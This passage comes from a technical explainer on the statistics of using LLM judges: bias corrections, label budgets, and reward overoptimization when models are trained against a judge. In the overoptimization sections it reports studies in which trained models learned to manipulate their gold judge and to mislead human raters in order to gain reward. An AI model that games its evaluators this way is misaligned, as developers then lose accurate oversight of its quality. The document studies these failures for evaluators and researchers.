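Here p is the judge's pass rate and n is the number of replies that only the judge evaluated. The first part is the uncertainty in the judge's pass rate, and the second is the uncertainty in its average error. In the example, the two parts are 0.000021 and 0.00105, so the standard error is about 0.033. The 10,000 judge verdicts reduced it only from 0.035 to 0.033, about as much as 24 extra human labels would. A million verdicts would reduce it only to 0.032, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

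A tuned version called PPI++ does somewhat better by using only part of the judge's information:

estimate = human rate on labeled replies + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on labeled replies)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones. In the example it is about 0.56, which gives a standard error of 0.029.

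The method based on error rates does much worse. According to Lee and colleagues, its variance is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

The labeled sample contains m₀ bad replies and m₁ good ones, here 80 and 120.

| Method | Standard error | Human labels that would give the same precision alone |
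|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Subtracting the average error | 0.033 | 224 |
| PPI++ | 0.029 | 278 |
| Using the error rates | 0.056 | 78 |

The error-rate method uses the labels only to learn how the judge errs and ignores that 60% of the labeled replies were good. This wastes information when the labels are a fresh random sample, but it lets the method work when the labels come from a batch with a different pass rate. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for an evaluator with fresh labels, while the error-rate method is better suited to tracking a product between rounds of labeling.

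If half of all outputs are good and the judge's sensitivity equals its specificity, the error-rate method is more precise than the same number of human labels alone once both rates exceed about 0.854. With a judge that accurate, PPI++ would already be as precise as twice as many human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the error-rate method to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

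### The limit on label savings

The best saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, with each pass counted as 1 and each fail as 0. With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ multiplies the value of each human label by:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example, ρ² is about 0.29, so each label is worth 1.4. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method (one whose estimates are correct on average) can do better when the labels are a random sample and the method uses only the pass or fail verdicts. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

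The main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system it evaluates is correct, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of them. The judge then makes 100 errors, as many as the system does. Its verdicts are most informative if it fails all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 right ones. Even then, half of the answers it fails are right. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge passes every answer. It still agrees with people on 90% of them, but its verdicts contain no information and save no labels.

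The theorem matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, a weaker judge will usually meet the theorem's condition. The condition often fails when judging is easier than answering, for instance when the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge with one-tenth as many errors could in principle make each human label worth 20 labels.

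The theorem doesn't apply to the worked example, because the judge agrees with people on 78% of replies and the product's pass rate is only 60%. Each human label is still worth only 1.4 labels used without the judge, so the saving can be small even when the theorem doesn't apply. Tests by Dorner and colleagues show the same. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two even when GPT-4 judged weaker models such as Llama 3 70B. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, it stayed below two for all six systems.

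Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B but less than that for the stronger Claude 3.5. The researchers prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with such scores, but they do not rule out larger gains from methods that accept a small bias or choose which outputs people label. They tried choosing outputs by dividing them into groups and sampling from each, which rarely did better than a factor of two near the frontier.

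The theorem also doesn't apply to comparisons between two similar systems. Each wins about half the time, so almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than either system wins. But using the judge saves few human labels unless agreement is high. If the judge's errors favor neither side, agreement must reach about 85% before each label is worth two labels used without the judge. The judges in DSArena agreed with users on 66% to 67% of pairs, which would make each label worth only about 1.12.

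*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, based on simulations, that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. By the formula above, each human label is worth 1.67 labels when ρ² is 0.4 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. The judge in the worked example falls between the two thresholds, so it might be worth using if its verdicts cost almost nothing.

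### Why each system needs its own labels

An evaluator comparing two systems may be tempted to label replies from only one and apply the same correction to both. This can't fix a wrong ranking. Subtracting the same average error from both pass rates leaves the difference unchanged, and using the same error rates divides it by J:

corrected difference = (judge's rate for A − judge's rate for B) / J

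As long as J is positive, the system that was ahead stays ahead, and the correction only makes the gap look larger.

A judge can make very different errors on different systems. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose the judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that gives the same answers scores 100%. A model that corrects five of the judge's mistakes but otherwise gives the same answers scores 95%, and a perfect model scores 84%, so the judge ranks the three in reverse order of accuracy.

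*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a less extreme reversal with real models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's scores without correction | −12.7 | −4.6 |
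| Error rates, shared by both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Error rates, separate for each model | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge scored the better model lower, and the shared correction made the error worse. Its 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, even though the true difference was positive. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval to between −64 and +53 points, which no longer ruled out a positive difference but didn't show which model was better. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the size of the difference.

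The mathematics result is more worrying because the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost equal. Failing to detect a difference in the judge's error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them, especially in a close comparison. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, along with the difference in J and its uncertainty. This requires labels for both systems, which removes much of the expected saving from sharing.

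Without correction, more verdicts make a biased comparison look more certain. Suppose two systems both have a true pass rate of 60%, but the judge passes 70% of one system's replies and 72% of the other's. With 10,000 replies from each, the difference is about three standard errors. It would be statistically significant in an ordinary test, even though it comes entirely from the judge's bias.

High agreement does not remove this danger. In simulations, Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because such scores contain little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system stands out. The paper also includes a study in which a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant result that was entirely false, even though the study had used several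 judges, a separate validation set and two human raters for some items.

### How reliable the intervals are

A correction should come with an interval that contains the true value about as often as its stated confidence level. Lee and colleagues checked this for the error-rate method in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true pass rates. Each simulation used 1,000 judged outputs, 200 labels, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The method's 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's scores alone almost never did, except at the few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

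They then tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using people's labels for a random 10% of the comparisons to correct GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on the rest. Across six models, the intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the average interval was 18 to 27 points wide, depending on the model, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

These tests drew the labels and the judged outputs from the same source, so the judge's error rates were the same for both. In Fiedler's simulations, even a small difference in error rates between two systems made the shared intervals miss the true value too often. The intervals account for random variation in which outputs people label, but not for the error from using one system's labels to correct another system's scores.

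Very small samples cause further problems. The tool that accompanies Arawjo's paper gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items or fewer than 15 human labels. With so few labels, a judge's estimated error rates can easily be implausible, and a method can gain precision by ruling out extreme values.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range suggested by the human labels. With the 200 labels in the worked example, the paper's default 75% ranges would be about 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.54 to 0.66 for specificity. The ranges narrow as people label more outputs.

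On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and setting separate ranges for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. With ordinary sampling, a 9% reduction would take about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction would take about 43% more.

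Limiting the judge's error rates to an allowed range introduces a small bias. If that range excludes the judge's true error rate, collecting more judge verdicts won't fix the estimate. When failures are rare, the range for false alarms matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in the judge's false-alarm rate distorts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the share of failures it catches. Shen and colleagues use the same labels to set the ranges and to make the estimate. This worked well in their tests, but their theory covers only fixed values chosen in advance.

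### Where to spend a label budget

Adding judge verdicts stops improving an estimate long before the verdicts become expensive. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant, using human labels for 30 queries and Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000. The judge reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labeling 18 more queries would have. Judging all 60,000 queries cost $946, but judging 3,000 gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query. A hundred judge verdicts for each human label was enough, and beyond that only more human labels improved precision.

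The correction can still be valuable when the judge's raw scores don't show the differences between systems. In a production search system, uncorrected scores could not separate three versions because the judge overrated all of them by similar amounts. Divekar ranked them using 100 labels that human experts produced in two hours, and an experiment with real users confirmed the order. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%.

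For the error-rate method, the evaluator also has to decide how many good and bad outputs to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each first, estimating the error rates, and then dividing the remaining budget by this rule:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

In the worked example, this gives 92 bad replies and 108 good ones, instead of the 80 and 120 in the random sample. The standard error falls only from 0.056 to 0.054, so the random sample was already close to the best split.

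The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows which outputs are good until people have labeled them. Selecting outputs that the judge failed, in order to find more bad ones, distorts the error rates. If people labeled only those outputs, specificity would appear to be 1 and sensitivity 0. An evaluator who oversamples them has to weight the results by how common passed and failed outputs are in the full set.

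When estimating an average, it is usually better to spend money on labeling new outputs than on having several people label the same ones. Suppose 60% of replies are good and two raters agree on 84% of all replies. Labeling 200 replies once gives a standard error of 0.035, while labeling 100 replies twice gives 0.045. A second label on the same reply only reduces the effect of disagreement between raters, whereas a new reply also adds information about the product. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones when the budget is large.

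But if no reply is labeled by two people, the evaluator can't measure how well people agree, and so has no human ceiling for the judge. In this example, a compromise is for one person to label 150 replies and a second person to label 50 of the same replies. The standard error rises to 0.039, and the evaluator can measure human agreement to within about 10 points. Choosing those 50 at random matters because people often ask for a second opinion on difficult cases, which would make agreement look too low.

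*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, shows how hard it can be to compare a judge with human annotators when few items are labeled by more than one person. Its judge matched 72.4% of 2,990 human preferences, excluding ties, while two annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had labeled. With so few pairs, the 59.1% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. If it includes ties, the fairer comparison is with the judge's agreement when ties count, which was only 51% to 53%. The judge would then agree with people less often than they agree with each other, not more often.

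It is worth having several raters label more of the same items when deciding whether a judge can replace human raters at all. The test by Omar and colleagues needs several labels per item. They checked it on 300 items with known answers, which people got right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Once a judge has passed such a test, the evaluator can use most later labels on new outputs, with one rater for each, and have several raters label a small shared set to check that people still agree.

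## What happens when models are trained against a judge

Correcting a judge with human labels works when the answers people label resemble the answers the judge scores. Training a model against the judge weakens that resemblance, because the model learns to write whatever raises the judge's score. A judge that agrees with people on nearly every ordinary answer can then fail, because training favors the answers it overrates.

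Suppose a judge scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly, but scores the remaining one, a bad answer, higher than any good answer. On a random sample, its accuracy will be about 99.9%. But if a developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be bad about 10% of the time (1 − 0.999^100). With 1,000 answers per question, it will be bad 63% of the time. The judge never changes, so rescoring an anchor set would show no drift.

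### True reward rises and then falls

Researchers call it overoptimization when a model is trained towards a judge's preferences past the point where a higher score means a better result for people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

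They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model's parameters change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods move the answers away from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. It is 0 when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they differ. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

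best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's true reward counts as 0. The coefficient α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

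| Answers to choose from (n) | Divergence | Distance (d) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

True reward peaks at a distance of α / 2β = 2, which corresponds to a divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers then gives barely more true reward than choosing the best of four. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. The real curves had the same shape. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

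With reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

For true reward to fall, the judge's errors must get worse as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped adding quality. Random errors alone would only make the gains smaller. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers still helps, but half as much as the scores suggest.

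Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak in true reward. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at about the same divergence. To keep the model close to its starting point, developers often subtract a divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, limiting the damage but giving no more true reward at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings, and that their formulas may break down once models can actively manipulate a reward model, which the models of 2022 could not do.

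### How much optimization the labels can support

Those formulas don't include a rule for how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly like this:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

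The reason is easiest to see if each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. No method can do better than finding the best of those 2M answers, whose expected reward grows with the square root of log 2M. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches about log M, and beyond that the developer risks optimizing for the reward model's errors. (The full formula also includes the share of labeled answers that are relevant to a given question.)

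A fixed divergence limit is therefore too strict for a reward model with many labels and too loose for one with few. But the benefit grows slowly with more labels. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, so the largest possible gain rises by only about 12%. The divergence limit can rise by 2.3, which for best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

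The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. With the larger reward models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

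Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and they used the gold model to find each peak. The rule can help developers plan, but because they have no gold model, they still need people to rate samples from several stages of training to find the actual peak.

### A good test result before training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with modern AI judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

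After this training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, but they had very different effects as training targets. Models trained against non-reasoning judges followed the 2022 pattern, in which scores from their own judge rose while scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Models trained against reasoning judges kept scoring very highly with the gold judge. Even training against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters led to better scores from the gold judge than training against a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion.

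When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the trained models had learned to get high scores by manipulating the gold judge instead of helping the user, even though the judge's prompt contained safeguards against such answers. The manipulation also worked on a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

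An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore now do what Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do. In experiments that use an AI model as the gold judge in place of people, a rising gold score normally counts as evidence of real improvement, but here it was evidence that the gold judge had failed too. A developer who checks training with a second, stronger judge faces the same risk and needs people to read some of the answers.

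### Why errors grow as the answers change

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains overoptimization as covariate shift, in which the inputs to a model change while the correct way to label them stays the same. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers written by the starting model. As training continues, the reward model has to score answers less and less like those.

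More labels for the starting model's answers may not make the reward model accurate on the answers that training later produces. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward model can only score length along a straight line. If all the labeled answers have between 100 and 200 words, the line that fits them best slopes upward, however many labels there are. Once training has pushed the answers to around 500 words, the line that fits the new answers best slopes downward. Real reward models are far more flexible, but the same problem arises whenever they can't represent human preferences exactly.

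The standard remedy is to have people compare the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on their choices, and continue training. Anthropic's 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants used this method. The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. If training covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round and the same coefficients throughout, true reward rises by:

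extra true reward = βd log k

Four rounds would thus add about 1.4βd. The formula predicts no improvement in the part of the problem caused by random errors, which also affect every new reward model.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested up to four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than people, labeled answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was safer than continuing from the latest version, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. These lessons may not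 all carry over to human labels or to language models much larger than the one tested, which had only 410 million parameters.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid collecting new labels by getting more out of the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the same labeled pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current model would be more likely to write:

weight = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

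If both answers are now three times as likely as before, the pair counts nine times as much. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, this weighting raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%.

The weighting may explain only a small part of that gain. Raw weights would vary enormously, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which means a pair that is a million times as likely as before counts only about 1.4% more. Their method also measures the divergence penalty from the latest version of the language model instead of the original. In a separate run, that change alone raised the preferred share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Weighting also can't reveal a preference about a kind of answer that no one has labeled.

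A judge's errors don't always grow during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers adjusted it on answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers. Across 25,600 answers per run, the judge's estimates differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 points for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout training. This is encouraging for questions with a correct answer, but it is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

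### When retraining makes matters worse

Retraining the judge helps if the new labels expose its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can also reinforce those errors, because the trained model writes the answers the judge learns from next. Once the model has found a weakness in the judge, most of its new answers may exploit it. A judge with limited capacity may then fit these answers and become less accurate on others, which creates new errors for the model to exploit. They call this feedback loop "alignment collapse".

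Their analysis starts from what the trained model's score depends on. Let θ be the trained model's parameters, and φ*(θ) the judge's parameters after retraining on that model's answers. J is the average score the model receives, minus any penalty for divergence. A small change in θ affects J in two ways:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The first part is the direct effect, in which the model writes different answers and the current judge scores them differently. The second part is the effect through retraining. Different answers change the judge's training data, which changes the judge and its future scores. Standard methods account for only the first part and treat the judge as fixed.

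The researchers' remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an estimate of the second part to each answer's score. For a judge that learns to minimize its squared error, the practical version is:

adjusted score = r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖²

Here r is the judge's score, U is the answer's true value, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The term ‖∇r‖² measures how much retraining on the answer would change its score. Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 for two answers. The judge scores the first 8, but its true value is 5. The judge scores the second 7, which is its true value. The adjusted scores are 6.5 and 7, so the better answer now ranks higher. The formula also raises the scores of answers that the judge underrates.

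The practical version is safer than the theory behind it. The theory's exact second part favors any answer that would lead the retrained judge to give higher scores in general, which could include answers that make the judge too lenient. The practical version measures only how retraining on an answer changes that answer's own score. It still relies on labels that reflect true value, so if training has made bad answers convincing to human raters as well, U will be too high and the correction too small.

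Developers don't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the judge's last two versions. The method moves each answer's score further in the direction that the latest retraining moved it. For example, if retraining lowered the score, the judge had probably overrated the answer, so the method lowers the score further.

The researchers tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt, learned from the one with the highest score, and supplied new data for the judge. The researchers used a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B in place of people. The resulting models then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

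| Compared with standard retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the stand-in's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated preferences | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is clear, but this version of FPO used the stand-in's preferences to choose among the eight answers, and standard retraining did not. Some of its advantage may come from that extra information. The second version is the one a developer could use, and its advantage is small, with a win rate of 52.5% when ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

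The experiment also compares FPO only with standard retraining, not with the starting model, so it doesn't show that standard retraining made the model worse. The evidence for collapse comes from small simulations. In one, standard retraining first approached the best possible answer and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true values reached that answer. The mathematical analysis assumes that the judge's training always has a single best solution, which isn't true of large neural networks.

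Simpler precautions may prevent much of the damage. In the simulations, collapse was most likely when the judge was too simple to represent the true values, and standard retraining often worked much better when the judge had more capacity. The Llama experiment retrained only the judge's final layer, which severely limited what it could learn. Pooling labels from every round should also help, because the judge then keeps learning from ordinary answers as well as the latest ones. Wolf and colleagues got their best results this way.

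### Updating the judge from the model's internal states

FPO keeps the judge's usual training and changes the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the judge, using a method called R2M that needs no new human labels. The judge is a reward model that receives each answer's text along with the hidden states of the model being trained, which are the numbers that model computes internally as it processes the text. The hidden states change during training, so they can help the reward model adjust to the other model's new behavior.

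After each training step, the method updates a small part of the reward model. For each prompt, it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. It also trains the reward model to spread its scores further apart, because answers to the same prompt become more alike during training.

The researchers tested R2M with Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. The table shows win rates corrected for answer length.

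| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 28.4% |
| Updated without hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |

The hidden states therefore helped. The updated reward model also chose the preferred answer in 78.6% of test pairs from a public preference dataset, up from 72.3% for the original.

These results don't show that the method prevents overoptimization. The reward model learns from its own rankings, so if its top answer exploits an error, the update strengthens that error. Retraining on human labels can correct such a mistake, and even weighting the old labels keeps the reward model tied to real human choices. The accuracy test also used pairs from an existing dataset, not answers from a model trained to score well on this reward model. The higher win rate on AlpacaEval was judged only by another AI.

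### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarded training, the same model writes the answers and judges them. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used this method to teach the small Gemma-4 model to argue about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that each one involved two duties that were impossible to fulfill together. The model argued each case from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism, for a total of 780 prompts.

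For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for being longer than the others. The judge and the writer shared parameters, so each training step changed both.

The researchers checked the judge before and after training on pairs of arguments that people had rated. They also tested the model's own moral judgment.

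| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *As a judge of arguments* | | |
| Agreed with people, on pairs that both versions resolved | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Left the pair unresolved | 33.5% | 47.3% |
| *As an adviser* | | |
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
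| Sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained judge resolved far fewer pairs than the original. The first row alone makes training look harmless because it covers only the pairs that both versions resolved. If the trained judge was right on 78.5% of the pairs it resolved, as the original was, it gave a correct and stable verdict on about 41% of all pairs, down from 52%.

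The model also became more decisive but not wiser. It used words such as "must" and "should" much more often, which was the feature the reward favored most. Its verdicts on dilemmas became more stable, but it was slightly worse at finding the moral of a fable and no less likely to side with the storyteller. The larger Gemma-4 model, which was not used in training, rescored the advice and also rated it more direct and more accepting of the user's framing. Adding four well-chosen examples to the original model's prompt made its verdicts even more stable than training did, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

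The researchers ran each version of the training only once. They never trained the model against a separate, fixed judge, so the changes may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from self-judging. People rated only arguments by human writers, so the stable agreement of 82% does not show how well the judge assessed the arguments that the model was rewarded for writing.

Other kinds of training can also change how a model judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from their base versions through training on example answers and then on preferences. The models' own stories became more predictable, but their preference for predictable stories when judging grew by less than one percentage point. They became more easily swayed by a story's length and by the order in which they saw the two stories they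 were comparing. A developer who uses one model as both writer and judge therefore needs to validate the judge again after each round of training, using human labels on the model's latest answers.

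## How to check a judge that is more accurate than its raters

Fresh human labels can show whether a judge still works after training, but only if the labels are right. As judges improve, more of their disagreements with raters will come from the raters' mistakes. An evaluator then needs another way to find out who is right, and whether one exists depends on the question the judge is answering.

### Questions of fact and questions of taste

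Some questions have answers that don't depend on what raters think, such as whether a program crashes on an empty input or whether a quotation appears in the cited article. Raters can get these wrong, even unanimously. Other questions are about what people want, such as whether a condolence letter sounds too formal. A rater's hasty vote on the letter can differ from what they would choose on reflection, but for these questions there is no higher standard than people's considered views. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes preferences as an area where people are more accurate than AI by definition.

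Many verdicts are only partly factual. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts graded AI models' advice on 413 management problems. They used a checklist of points that each answer had to cover and a rubric for broader qualities such as reasoning and communication. Two experts' checklist results correlated at 0.52, but their rubric scores correlated at only 0.29. Splitting a verdict into parts helps because an evaluator can look for independent evidence on the factual parts and leave the rest to people.

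### How agreement hides accuracy

Suppose raters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions of fact and get 70% right. One judge is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. Another judge copies all the raters' answers, including the mistakes.

| | Accurate judge | Copying judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 700 |
| Only the judge right | 270 | 0 |
| Only the rater right | 70 | 0 |
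| Both wrong | 30 | 300 |
| Agreement with raters | 66% | 100% |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 70% |

The accurate judge agrees with raters on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of questions. Even a perfect judge would agree with them on only 70%, so a judge that agrees more often than that must be repeating some of the raters' mistakes.

If errors were independent, agreement with the raters would still rank judges correctly. A judge that was right 70% of the time would agree with these raters on 58% of questions, compared with 66% for the better judge. Agreement is misleading when one judge shares more of the raters' mistakes than another, which is likely if that judge learned from similar raters.

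Agreement with raters is a much safer measure of a judge when the raters rarely err. The test by Omar and colleagues worked well on images that people labeled with 94% accuracy, but that doesn't show it would work with raters who are right 70% of the time. The statistical corrections for judge scores and the limit on label savings have the same weakness, because both treat human labels as correct.

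### Raters misled by training

Training a model can make its raters less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten minutes to check a program. The researchers then compared people's verdicts with trusted answers.

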